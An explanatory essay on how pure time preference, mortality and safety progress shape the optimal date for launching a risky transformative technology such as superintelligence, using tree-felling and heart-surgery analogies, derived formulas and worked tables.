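# Discounting the future when deciding whether to delay a risky transformative technology

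## What a discount rate is and how it prices waiting

A person who gives the distant future less weight than the near future has a reason to delay a technology that might kill everyone soon and whose benefits would come over centuries. The same preference can be a reason to hurry, because every year of waiting postpones the better life that the technology would bring.

Both arguments are about a transition, the moment when people launch a technology that either succeeds and permanently changes life or fails catastrophically. They can launch early and accept a high risk, or spend more years on safety and launch later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) combines the two arguments in one model of when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Bostrom found that discounting always makes the best launch date later if a successful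 transition only lengthens lives. If it also makes life much better, discounting can make the best date earlier.

Very little of the arithmetic is specific to AI. Most of it comes from older economics on investment and on when to fell a tree, and it is much easier to learn from the tree example.

### Present value

A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts in a decision for each year it is delayed. For someone who discounts at 3% a year, £100 due next year is worth about £97 now, since £100 divided by 1.03 is £97.09. If the money comes in ten years, she divides by 1.03 ten times and gets about £74. If it comes in a century, it is worth about £5 to her now. Economists call each of these figures a present value, meaning the sum today that she would find as good as the later benefit.

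Exponential discounting divides a benefit by the same factor for each year of delay. The continuous version, which makes the algebra easier, gives a benefit t years away the weight e^(−0.03t) at a 3% rate, where e is about 2.718. Both versions give a weight of about 0.74 after ten years and 0.05 after a hundred, so the choice between them hardly matters.

What makes exponential discounting special is that only the gap between two dates affects how a person ranks them. At 3%, she prefers £100 in year ten to £102 in year eleven, and when year ten arrives she still prefers it. The mere passing of time never gives her a reason to tear up a plan. (Real people often put extra weight on the immediate present, and then their plans do shift.)

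The present value of a benefit that arrives over many years is the sum of the present values of each year's benefit. For a stream of £1 a year that never ends, this sum is £1 divided by the discount rate, or about £33 at 3%. Most of that £33 comes from the first few decades, with half coming from the first 23 years and only 5% from everything after the first century.

### Three reasons for discounting

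People discount the future for different reasons, and the term "discount rate" covers all of them. Confusing these reasons causes errors in life-and-death problems, so it is useful to separate them.

One reason to discount the future is pure time preference, written ρ (rho). This is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. Suppose a headache next year is certain and will hurt exactly as much as one today. Someone who minds it less just because it comes later has a positive ρ. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this attitude is justified, especially when the later headache is somebody else's.

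Another reason to discount is that the person may never receive the benefit, because she may die first or the project may collapse before it pays. Even a perfectly patient person with a 10% chance of dying before a payment arrives should count it at 90% of its face value.

Extra consumption does less good for richer people. An extra £100 matters more to someone who lives on £10,000 a year than to someone who lives on £40,000. If people fifty years from now will be richer, an extra £100 for them does less good than an extra £100 for people today, even if everyone's welfare counts equally.

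Economists combine pure time preference with this effect of growing wealth in the Ramsey rule, which carries the name of the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

consumption discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. The symbol η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses worth as people get richer. When consumption rises by 1%, the worth of one more pound falls by about η%. Doubling a person's consumption halves the worth of her next pound if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

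With ρ at 1%, η at 1.5 and growth at 2%, the rule gives a discount rate of 1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%. If ρ is zero, the planner has no pure time preference, but she still discounts consumption at 3% a year because she expects later people to be richer. If she expected them to be poorer, g would be negative, and with ρ at zero she would give later consumption more weight than present consumption. So a positive discount rate on money is not evidence of impatience. The rule has no separate term for the chance of not being around later, so analysts who want to include it often add it to ρ.

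The Ramsey rule applies to consumption, though, and the benefits of a transition are mostly not consumption. Bostrom counts them in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life weighted by how good it is. If people are richer after the transition and their lives are better for it, the quality weight already includes that improvement. Applying the η × g term as well would discount their benefits for wealth that the QALYs already take into account. Only ρ should remain, plus some treatment of the chance of dying.

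Analysts should therefore check what a discount rate from public cost–benefit analysis includes before applying it to years of life. Bostrom uses 1.5%, 3% and 5% as his low, medium and high rates, and he means them as pure time preference only. A 3% rate is ordinary for discounting money but high for pure time preference. At that rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about as much as 18 days of equally good life today.

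### When to cut down a tree

Suppose a landowner has a single tree whose timber gains value as it grows. She will sell the timber once and earn nothing from the tree until then. When should she fell it?

Write V(t) for the value of the timber when the tree is t years old. Its present value, judged from the day of planting, is V(t) × e^(−ρt). (A real forester would use the interest rate on her money in place of ρ, and the arithmetic would be the same.) If she waits one more year, the timber gains some percentage in value, but she also gets the money a year later, which costs her ρ per cent. While the tree grows faster than that, waiting pays. Young trees put on value quickly and old trees slowly, so there comes an age at which growth has slowed to exactly the discount rate. That is the age at which to cut:

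V′(t) / V(t) = ρ

The left-hand side is the tree's proportional growth, the yearly gain as a fraction of what the timber is already worth.

Suppose the timber's value grows as the square root of the tree's age, so that it is worth £100 at one year, £200 at four and £500 at twenty-five. At age t, the value is growing at a rate of 1/(2t) per year. The best time to cut the tree is when this rate has fallen to the discount rate ρ, which happens at age 1/(2ρ). An owner who discounts at 2% should therefore wait 25 years, and one who discounts at 5% should wait only 10.

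| Age at felling | Price of the timber | Present value at 2% | Present value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | £316 | £259 | £192 |
| 25 years | £500 | £303 | £143 |
| 40 years | £632 | £284 | £86 |

The less patient owner takes £316 rather than wait fifteen more years for £500. At her discount rate this is the right choice, because the extra £184 does not make up for the wait.

Foresters who plan to replant face a slightly harder problem, for which Faustmann worked out a formula in 1849. An old tree takes up land where a young one could grow, so delaying felling also delays every later crop. This makes the best age for felling somewhat lower than for a single tree. A transition happens once, so the single tree is the closer model.

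A higher discount rate doesn't always favor acting sooner, because people can postpone costs as well as benefits. Luo and Shevchenko (2013), in *When to Bite the Bullet?*, studied when to adopt a policy that slows global warming in return for a one-off payment. They used a discount rate of 5% and at first kept the payment fixed. Each year of delay then made the payment 5% cheaper in present value, while the damage from warming grew by less than 4% a year. In the version of their model without random fluctuations, the cheapest plan was to wait 53 years. They thought the fixed payment rather unrealistic. When they let it grow at 5% a year, delay no longer reduced its present value, and the best plan was to act at once.

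Launching a risky technology later postpones both its benefits and the day on which it might kill everyone.

### Fire, and the danger of counting death twice

A tree can burn before its owner sells it. Reed (1984), in *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation*, studied how this risk changes the best felling age, assuming that the yearly chance of fire is constant and that a fire leaves nothing to sell. He found that the owner should choose the felling age as if there were no fires and her discount rate were higher.

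For the single tree the reason fits on one line. If the yearly chance of fire is λ (lambda), the tree survives to age t with probability e^(−λt), and the expected present value of the timber is

V(t) × e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) = V(t) × e^(−(λ + ρ)t)

The yearly risk of fire adds to the discount rate. An owner who discounts at 2% and faces a 3% yearly chance of fire should fell the tree at ten years, and so should an owner who discounts at 5% and has a fireproof tree. It is therefore impossible to tell from the felling date alone whether an owner is worried about fire or impatient.

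Reed and Apaloo, in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*, found the same result for owners who also thin their forests by cutting some trees early to sell. The discount rate again rises by the yearly chance of fire, as long as thinning doesn't change that chance.

The equivalence depends on the loss being total. In the master's thesis *The Optimality of Continuous Cover versus Rotation Forestry*, Pato (2020) lets owners sell burnt timber. If it fetches the full price, a higher fire risk makes the best felling age *later*. Fire then destroys no timber value, but it forces owners to clear their land at times they would not have chosen. That makes bare land worth less, so owners give up less by keeping an old stand on it. If burnt timber fetches only part of the price, a higher fire risk can make the best felling age earlier or later. For someone waiting for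 a cure, however, dying first is a total loss, so Reed's assumption is the right one.

A yearly chance of death works like extra discounting, so the two rates can be added, but this also makes it easy to count mortality twice. Suppose a person has a 2.5% yearly chance of dying and a pure time preference of 3%. She should give a year of life ten years from now a weight of e^(−0.55), or 58%. If an analyst chooses a discount rate of 5.5% because people may not be around to enjoy later benefits, and then also multiplies by her probability of survival, he gets e^(−0.8), or 45%. Bostrom's model includes mortality separately, so he warns against including it in the discount rate as well.

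### Two effects of a higher rate

The tree's owner gets the whole price on the day she fells it. When a payoff arrives all at once like this, the only effect of a higher discount rate is to raise the cost of waiting. If the payoff is worth £100 on the day it arrives, a year's delay costs about £2 at a rate of 2% and about £5 at 5%, so she should fell the tree sooner at the higher rate.

Most of what people would gain from a successful transition, by contrast, is a very long run of good years. A higher discount rate lowers the present value of those years even if the transition isn't delayed. An endless stream of good years has a present value of 50 good years at a 2% rate, but only 20 at 5%. A person's current life loses much less of its value, because more of it is in the near future. As the rate rises, she therefore has less reason to risk that life for a much longer one, which favors waiting.

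For the endless stream, the two effects cancel exactly. A year's delay loses 2% of 50 years at the lower rate and 5% of 20 years at the higher rate, and both come to one year. The higher rate raises the share lost and lowers the value of the stream by the same factor. Someone who starts an endless stream a year late misses one year of it, whatever her discount rate. The effects are no longer equal once people can die while they wait or the launch can go wrong, and which is larger then depends on the numbers.

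The same two effects appear in business investment. Chetty's *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (2004) considers firms that can't undo an investment but can learn more about its prospects by waiting. His example is a drug company that does not yet know which of its drugs will succeed. A higher interest rate makes fewer drugs worth producing. It also makes delay more expensive, because the company keeps paying interest on its debts until the profits come in.

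A hypothetical drug illustrates the second point. It costs 100 to bring to market and has a 90% chance of earning 300 a year after the investment. Otherwise it earns nothing. One more year of research would reveal which outcome to expect. At an interest rate of 5%, investing now is worth 157 and waiting for the research is worth 159, so the company waits. At 10%, investing now is worth 145 and waiting is worth 141, so the higher rate leads the company to invest immediately. Another drug costs 100 and is certain to earn 108 a year later. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% turns its small profit into a small loss, so the company drops it.

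In Chetty's model, a firm invests immediately if the project has a positive expected profit and another round of learning would raise that profit by less than the interest rate. The second condition is the tree-cutting rule, with growth in knowledge in place of growth in timber. Chetty showed that total investment across all firms rises with the interest rate when the rate is low and falls when it is high, which is the "backward-bending" curve of his title.

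This is a good precedent for the reversal in Bostrom's model, but the two models differ. Chetty's rate is an interest rate on money, and his firms wait to find out whether a project is good and can drop it if it isn't, whereas delay in the basic transition problem makes the launch itself less dangerous.

### A patient who can choose the date of the operation

The tree example also leaves out most of what makes a transition hard, because a tree gives its owner nothing while it grows and is safe to fell. Bostrom offers a better comparison, to a patient with severe heart disease. He objects to other writers' likening the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play is unharmed, while people who decline a transition go on dying of age and disease.

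Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much larger risk, all of it on one day, but if it goes well she gets many more years in better health. If she waits, a more skilful surgeon or a safer method may become available, but the disease continues and she puts off the healthy life that the operation might have given her.

Bostrom describes a patient who has only months to live if nobody operates. His model of the transition runs over years, so the patient's case here will also run over years. Four quantities describe her position, apart from her pure time preference.

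Her hazard rate is her yearly chance of dying, which is m0 before the operation and m1 after a successful one. If a hazard rate stays constant, the average time left is 1 divided by it. Bostrom sets m0 at 0.025, which gives 40 more years, roughly what an average person alive today can expect. He sets m1 at about 0.0007, which gives 1,400 years. That rate is close to the present death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and using it assumes that medicine after the transition could keep everyone's risk that low. A constant hazard rate is a simplification, because real people's risk climbs steeply with age. At a constant 0.025, 8% of those alive today would still be living a century from now.

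A worse version of the double-counting mistake is to ignore the difference between the two hazard rates. Suppose an analyst adds the 2.5% annual chance of dying to the 3% pure time preference, discounts everything at 5.5%, and leaves mortality out of the rest of the calculation. He counts death only once, but he applies the patient's original risk of death even after a successful operation. He therefore values her life at 1/0.055, or about 18 years, both without the operation and after a successful one, and concludes that 1,360 extra years of life are worth nothing. If he keeps the hazard separate and lets it fall when the operation succeeds, her life afterwards is worth about 33 years at a 3% pure time preference.

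The quality ratio, Q, is how many times as good a year of life is after success as before it. Bostrom writes q0 for the quality of a year before and q1 for the quality of a year after, so Q is q1/q0. If the operation gives the patient more years but leaves her just as breathless, Q is 1. If she would value one year in restored health as much as two in her present state, Q is 2.

The initial risk, p0, is the chance that the operation would kill her if she had it today. For the transition, it is the chance of catastrophe if people launched the technology today.

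The rate of safety progress, r, is the continuous yearly rate at which that risk falls while she waits. After t years the risk is p0 × e^(−rt). If surgeons remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 rather than 0.10 because the fall compounds continuously. Starting from 20%, the risk is 18% after one year, 12% after five and 7% after ten. The patient's reason to wait weakens with time, much as the tree's growth slows with age, because the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points and the tenth by less than one.

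The comparison is limited because a patient consents to her own operation, while a launch puts everyone at risk, including people who would have refused. Bostrom also admits that there may be no single launch date, since a technology can spread gradually. He uses one date because it makes the structure easier to see.

Suppose the patient, with a 20% initial risk and a 3% pure time preference, is deciding whether to delay the operation from this year to next. If she waits, she gets another year of her current life, provided she survives it, and an operation that is two percentage points less risky. But she also faces a 2.5% chance of dying before the operation, and everything it might give her loses a further 3% of its value because it comes a year later. Her discount rate determines both that 3% loss and how much the life after the operation is worth to her.

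## When the transition only makes life longer, discounting favours waiting

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Success makes people's lives longer but no better, so Q is 1. The average person has 40 years left without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

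Bostrom gets the rough figure of 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. A more precise figure would change little, since even with 50 years instead, the highest tolerable risk would still be 96%. The length of life after success matters far more. If the technology did not affect ageing and added only 20 years, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%.

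Bostrom also posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where one reader took the 97% to be an acceptable level of risk under the model. Bostrom replied that this description would be misleading. The calculation shows only that, if its assumptions hold, launching raises life expectancy at any level of risk up to 97%.

### Discounting the now-or-never choice

With a constant hazard rate m and a pure time preference ρ, the rest of a person's life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. Launching is therefore better than never launching if (1 − x)/(m1 + ρ) is greater than 1/(m0 + ρ), or in other words if

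x < 1 − (m1 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ)

| Pure time preference | Worth of life without a launch | Worth of life after success | Ratio | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 years | 1,400 years | 35 | 97% |
| 1.5% | 25.0 | 63.6 | 2.5 | 61% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 1.5 | 32% |

The discounted percentages follow from Bostrom's formulas and agree with his results, though he does not print them. For example, he finds that at a 3% discount rate, if safety never improves, people should launch at once when the risk is 20% and never launch when it is 50%.

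The tolerable risk falls so far because discounting removes a larger share of the long life's value than of the short one's. At 3%, the short life loses a little over half its value and the long one almost 98%. Someone who discounts at that rate cares very little about anything after the first two centuries, so she values the life a successful launch offers at less than twice the one she already has.

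For the same reason, she need not worry much about whether 1,400 years is the right figure. Another reader objected that it looked arbitrary, since Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million or a billion. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate the point. Without discounting, a billion years would raise the tolerable risk to almost 100%, but at a 3% discount rate, even an endless life would raise it only from 44% to 45%.

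### Choosing the date

A now-or-never choice leaves out the heart patient's most important option, having the operation later. Suppose again that her risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, and that she discounts at 3%.

If she has the operation today, she has an 80% chance of a life worth 32.6 discounted years, which comes to 26.05. If she waits a year, she first gets a year of her present life, worth 0.97 rather than 1 because she might die during it and because she discounts it. The operation then has an 82% chance of success and is worth 26.70 on the day. Multiplying this by 0.946, to allow for the chance of dying first and for the delay, gives 25.27. Waiting is therefore worth 26.24 in total, about 0.2 discounted years, or ten weeks, more than operating today.

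A second year of waiting adds about 0.09, a third adds about 0.01, and a fourth makes her worse off. The best date is 2.6 years away.

The general formula adds up the same pieces. For a launch after t years, the expected discounted years are

(1 − e^(−(m0 + ρ)t))/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0 + ρ)t) × (1 − p0 × e^(−rt))/(m1 + ρ)

The first term is the value of life before the launch. The second is the value of life after it, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by a weight that reflects the delay and the chance of surviving until the launch.

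To find the best date, let P be the risk at some moment and consider waiting slightly longer. For each year of waiting, a person gains one year of her present life. The fall in risk also gains her rP/(m1 + ρ), since she is that much more likely to get the long life. Against this, she loses a share m0 + ρ of what the launch is worth, which is (1 − P)/(m1 + ρ). At the best date the gains equal the loss. Multiplying everything by m1 + ρ gives

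m1 + ρ + rP = (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)

and solving for P gives the risk threshold:

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r + ρ)

While the risk is above P*, people should wait. Once it has fallen to P*, they should launch. The time this takes is

t* = ln(p0/P*)/r

and if the risk is at or below P* today, the best delay is zero. These are the results of Bostrom's Appendix A, which leaves out discounting, and Appendix B, which includes it. (An intermediate line in Appendix B has the exponential on the wrong side of the equation, but his final formula is right.)

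If r is zero, P* is the same as the tolerable risk in the now-or-never choice. If the launch can become safer, P* is much lower. Without discounting, and with risk falling by 10% a year, it is 19%. So a person who would accept a 97% risk in a now-or-never choice should delay the launch if she is free to wait and the risk is above 19%.

The formula also assumes that all the danger falls on a single day. Bostrom expects its lessons to carry over to gradual deployment, but that might bring some of the new medicine before most of the danger, or the other way round, and either would change how much is lost by waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier paper, also assumes a constant background hazard and a transition risk that falls exponentially.

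### Why impatience doesn't favor an early launch here

In the formula for P*, ρ appears only in the denominator. A higher ρ therefore lowers the risk threshold, and people should wait longer for the risk to reach it.

This is a little surprising, because discounting also increases the loss from waiting. Bostrom's explanation is that discounting makes the long life worth less, but that doesn't explain why the loss from postponing that life never outweighs this effect.

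Suppose the risk is 18.6% and falls by 10% a year. Without discounting, this risk is exactly the threshold, so the patient is indifferent between going ahead now and waiting a little longer. The table gives her gains and losses per year of further waiting.

| Effect of waiting | No discounting | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Living her present life meanwhile | +1.0 years | +1.0 years |
| A safer operation | +27.5 | +0.64 |
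| The chance of dying first | −28.5 | −0.66 |
| Postponing the life afterwards | 0 | −0.79 |
| Balance | 0 | about +0.2 |

Without discounting, the year of present life is tiny compared with the other two amounts. A 3% rate divides both of those by 43. They still nearly cancel each other out, but the year of present life is now the largest item in the column.

Discounting also introduces a new cost, since the patient gets her long life later. In this example the cost is 0.79 years. When Q is 1, it can never be as much as the full year that postponing an endless stream would cost, because the patient's later years are neither endless nor certain. Meanwhile she lives a year that is just as good as the ones she is putting off. (If the later years were much better than the present ones, the cost could exceed what she gains, and this is how discounting can come to favor an early launch.)

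### A 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.105. Without discounting, the threshold is

P* = (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105) = 18.6%

The natural logarithm of 0.5/0.186 is 0.99, and dividing this by 0.105 gives a delay of 9.4 years. Discounting affects the calculation only by making the denominator of P* larger.

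| Pure time preference | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 10.4 years |
| 3% | 15.1% | 11.3 years |
| 5% | 13.5% | 12.5 years |

At a 3% discount rate, an immediate launch is worth 16.3 discounted years to the average person, never launching is worth 18.2, and launching after 11.3 years is worth 23.2. She would therefore rather never have the technology than have it today, but would much rather wait 11.3 years for it than do either. At the model's death rate, though, a quarter of the people alive today would die during that wait.

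Waiting at all matters much more than choosing the exact date. Discounting always favours a longer wait in this model, but in this example the two extra years add little. If someone who discounts at 3% launched after 9.4 years, as if she didn't discount at all, she would lose about 0.1 discounted years, or a little over a month.

### How many people die while others wait

A constant hazard of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Bostrom writes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. The model therefore makes the first year of waiting about three times as deadly as it really is.

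This pushes the best date too early. The comparison of gains and losses works at any moment with the death rate at that moment, so we can try the lower figure. With m0 at 0.8% and no discounting, the threshold in the 50% example is about 6%, and the best delay is about 20 years. That is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. Using actual life tables should give an answer between 9.4 and 20 years. With the lower death rate, a 3% discount rate still lengthens the delay, to about 22 years, because ρ still appears only in the denominator.

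The death rate could also change for other reasons while people wait. Several LessWrong readers complained that Bostrom gave too little attention to ways of living longer without superintelligence, such as better biotechnology or preserving people's brains until someone can revive them. He modelled a fall in mortality before launch as a separate scenario but didn't put a probability on it. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better. But he also pointed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which could kill many people during the wait.

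In the undiscounted example, if people could expect 80 more years without a launch instead of 40, the best delay would grow from 9.4 to 15.3 years. If new dangers doubled the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 5%, the best delay would shrink to 4.3 years. Both changes are larger than the two years that a 3% discount rate adds. If ordinary medicine could give everyone the full 1,400 years, a launch with Q at 1 would offer people nothing they didn't already have, so no risk would be worth taking and P* would be zero.

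### Fast and slow safety progress

Faster safety progress makes waiting more rewarding, which lowers the risk people should accept, but it also brings the risk down to that level sooner. Bostrom found that very fast and very slow progress therefore both favor an early launch, while intermediate rates favor the longest delays.

His results for an initial risk of 50% show the pattern in the undiscounted column, and also show how discounting breaks it.

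| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 1.5% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | never | never |
| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | 142 years | 448 years |
| 1% | launch now | 3.0 years | 29.1 years | 55.7 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

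When risk falls by 90% a year, people should wait until it is about 1%, which takes less than two years. When it falls by 1% a year and nobody discounts, they should launch once it is below 69%. The initial risk of 50% is already below that, so they should launch at once rather than spend their remaining years waiting for small improvements. Without discounting, the longest delay from a 50% start is 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.6% a year. If it falls by less than about 2.3% a year, an immediate launch is best.

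The rows for slow progress are very different at a 3% discount rate. As the now-or-never calculation showed, someone who discounts at 3% would not accept a risk above 44% even if she could never launch later. So she won't launch at a 50% risk, however slow progress is, and slower progress only makes her wait longer. Bostrom's claim about slow progress holds when the initial risk is below the level people would tolerate in a now-or-never choice. Discounting lowers that level, so the claim covers fewer cases.

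For people alive today, the longest delays in the table are hardly different from never launching. At the model's death rate, only about 3% of them would still be alive after 142 years. Bostrom's longest delay at a 3% discount rate is 825 years, for an initial risk of 99% that falls by 0.1% a year. About nine of today's eight billion people would live to see that launch.

But discounting hardly matters when risk falls quickly. If risk halves each year, r is 0.69, and adding 0.03 or 0.05 to the denominator makes little difference. Discounting is also irrelevant when the initial risk is low enough. If that risk is 5% and falls by 10% a year or less, launching immediately is best at every discount rate in the table.

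So the best date depends heavily on how quickly safety improves, which Bostrom does not measure. He tries seven rates, from no progress to a 99% fall in risk each year, and admits that some of the extreme values may be unrealistic. For a 50% initial risk and a 3% discount rate, the best delay could be 1.7 years, 11.3 years or forever, depending on the rate he assumes. He also assumes that the rate stays constant, though he drops this assumption in a later model. Without evidence about how fast the risk is falling, the formula can only show how the best date changes with the assumed rate.

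### A reader recodes the model

A LessWrong reader coded the undiscounted model and reproduced every figure in Bostrom's table except one. For an initial risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the reader got about 31.4. The formula for t* confirms the reader's figure. The printed figure is the correct delay for an initial risk of 80%, the adjacent entry in the table. The mistake doesn't affect the other results.

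The reader then asked how much life expectancy people would lose by waiting longer than the model's best date. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay without discounting is 8 months, which gives an expected 1,120 years of life. If people gave up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect 1,008 years each. Giving up a tenth delayed every launch in the table by at least four years, and many by 10 to 20.

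The reader also pointed out that the risk can still be high on the model's best launch date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best date comes when launching still has a 32% chance of killing everyone. The average person's life expectancy is then 774 years. It seemed strange to the reader not to wait a few decades until the risk was close to zero.

In the model, 40 years is too long to wait. The risk would fall to about 6%, but 63% of the people alive today would have died by then, and the average life expectancy of everyone alive today, measured from now, would be only about 507 years. The model leaves out anyone born later, which was a large part of the reader's objection. Even with them left out, discounting favours a longer wait. At a 3% discount rate, the best delay grows from 8.8 to 15.3 years, and the risk at launch falls from 32% to 23%.

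## When life afterwards is also better, discounting can penalise waiting

Suppose the heart operation would also cure the patient's breathlessness and make each year of her life twice as good, so that Q is 2. Her risk today is still 20%, and it still falls by 10% a year.

If she doesn't discount, the cure barely affects her decision, moving her best date from eight months away to about six. If she discounts at 3%, the cure moves her best date from 2.6 years away to today. Discounting gave her a reason to wait about two years longer when the operation only lengthened her life, but it gives her a reason not to wait at all when the operation also includes the cure.

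Repeating the earlier calculation for a one-year delay shows why. Measured in discounted years at her present quality of life, a successful operation is now worth 65.1, twice as much as before. Operating today gives her an 80% chance of that, or 52.1. If she waits a year, she gets 0.97 from the year itself and 50.5 from the later operation, or 51.5 in total. Waiting therefore loses her about seven months of life at its present quality, whereas it gained her ten weeks when Q was 1.

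Bostrom explains this reversal by an impatient person's dislike of putting off the better life, but says only that the improvement must be "sufficiently large". The exact minimum can be calculated from a formula in his Appendix C, and it depends heavily on how fast safety improves.

### Adding quality to the formula

The comparison of gains and losses from the last section needs only one change. Each year of waiting still gives a person one year of her present life, but everything that depends on a successful launch is now worth Q times as much. If P is the current risk, she gains 1 + rPQ/(m1 + ρ) from a year of waiting and loses (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)Q/(m1 + ρ). Setting the two equal and multiplying by (m1 + ρ)/Q gives

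(m1 + ρ)/Q + rP = (m0 + ρ)(1 − P)

and solving for P gives the risk threshold:

P* = [(m0 + ρ) − (m1 + ρ)/Q] / (m0 + ρ + r)

This is the threshold in Bostrom's Appendix C, written with Q in place of his separate quality weights. When Q is 1, the two ρ's in the numerator cancel, which leaves the earlier formula. When Q is above 1, they don't cancel, so a higher discount rate raises both the numerator and the denominator, and P* can move in either direction.

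The table shows what the patient gains and loses per year of further waiting. It assumes that Q is 2 and that her risk is 18.9%, exactly the threshold for someone who doesn't discount. As before, the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Effect of waiting | No discounting | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Living her present life meanwhile | +1.0 years | +1.0 years |
| A safer operation | +55.8 | +1.30 |
| The chance of dying first | −56.8 | −1.32 |
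| Postponing the life afterwards | 0 | −1.58 |
| Balance | 0 | −0.6 |

At a 3% discount rate, the gain from a safer operation and the loss from the chance of dying first still nearly cancel. The decision therefore depends on whether the year she lives while waiting is worth more than what she loses by postponing the better life. When Q was 1, postponing it lost her 0.79 years, less than the year she gained. Doubling the quality of the later life doubles that loss to 1.58 years, which makes waiting a mistake.

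### The infinitely impatient patient

It helps to consider an extreme case first. Imagine someone so impatient that she cares only about how good her life is right now. She ignores how long she will live and how much safer the operation will become, since both concern the future. If she doesn't have the operation, her present moment is worth 1. If she has it, the moment is worth Q with probability 1 − P and nothing with probability P. She therefore accepts the operation if (1 − P)Q is greater than 1, or in other words if

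P < 1 − 1/Q

When Q is 1, she accepts no risk at all, because the operation offers her nothing she cares about. When Q is 2, she accepts any risk below 50%, and when Q is 10, any risk below 90%. (The model counts death only as the loss of the welfare she would otherwise have had. Someone with a separate horror of dying would accept less.)

Nobody is this impatient, but raising an ordinary person's discount rate moves her threshold towards this extreme. Impatience makes her accept more risk and launch sooner if the extreme threshold is higher than her threshold without discounting, and makes her wait if it is lower.

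### How much better life has to be

Bostrom doesn't derive the exact condition, but it takes only a few lines of algebra. First, collect the terms in his formula that contain ρ:

P* = [(m0 − m1/Q) + ρ(1 − 1/Q)] / [(m0 + r) + ρ]

Write P*(0) for the threshold without discounting, which is (m0 − m1/Q)/(m0 + r). The first bracket in the numerator is then (m0 + r) × P*(0), so

P* = [(m0 + r) × P*(0) + ρ × (1 − 1/Q)] / [(m0 + r) + ρ]

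This is a weighted average of two thresholds. The perfectly patient person's threshold has a weight of m0 + r, and the infinitely impatient person's threshold, 1 − 1/Q, has a weight of ρ. With risk falling by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate gives the impatient threshold 19% of the total weight. A higher ρ gives it more, so P* rises with ρ exactly when

1 − 1/Q > (m0 − m1/Q)/(m0 + r)

Multiplying both sides by Q(m0 + r) gives

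(Q − 1)(m0 + r) > Qm0 − m1

Expanding the left-hand side and cancelling Qm0 leaves

Qr − m0 − r > −m1

and therefore

**Q > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r**

Discounting favours an earlier launch if Q is above this critical value and a later one if Q is below it. If Q equals the critical value, the discount rate has no effect on the best date.

The condition doesn't depend on the discount rate, so if a 1% rate makes someone's threshold higher than it would be without discounting, a 5% rate makes it higher still. The condition doesn't depend on the initial risk either, although someone whose initial risk is below her threshold at every discount rate will launch immediately in any case.

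The critical value depends on how large the fall in mortality would be compared with the speed of safety progress. The table gives it for the model's usual death rate of 2.5% a year and for the current worldwide rate of about 0.8%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Critical Q, 2.5% death rate | Critical Q, 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| 1% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 8.3 |

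For discounting to favour haste, life after the transition needs to be only slightly better than life now if safety improves by 10% a year or more, but 25 times better if safety improves by 0.1% a year. Since 2.5% is too high for the next few years, discounting probably starts to favour haste at a smaller improvement than the middle column suggests.

Safety progress matters so much because it determines how risky a launch a patient person would accept. When progress is fast, she waits until the risk is low, by which time launching would improve even the next year of her life in expectation. With 10% progress and a Q of 2, she launches at a risk of 18.9%, so the expected quality of the next year is 0.81 × 2, or about 1.6, times what it would be without a launch. An impatient person cares more about that next year, so she wants to launch sooner. When progress is slow, a patient person launches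 while the risk is still high, for the sake of the centuries she might gain. With 1% progress she launches at a risk of 70%, and the expected quality of the next year is only 0.6 times what it would be without a launch. An impatient person is less willing to make that sacrifice.

### The 50% example again

Here are the best delays for larger improvements in quality, using the last section's main example of an initial 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

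| Pure time preference | Q = 1 | Q = 1.23 | Q = 2 | Q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.3 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

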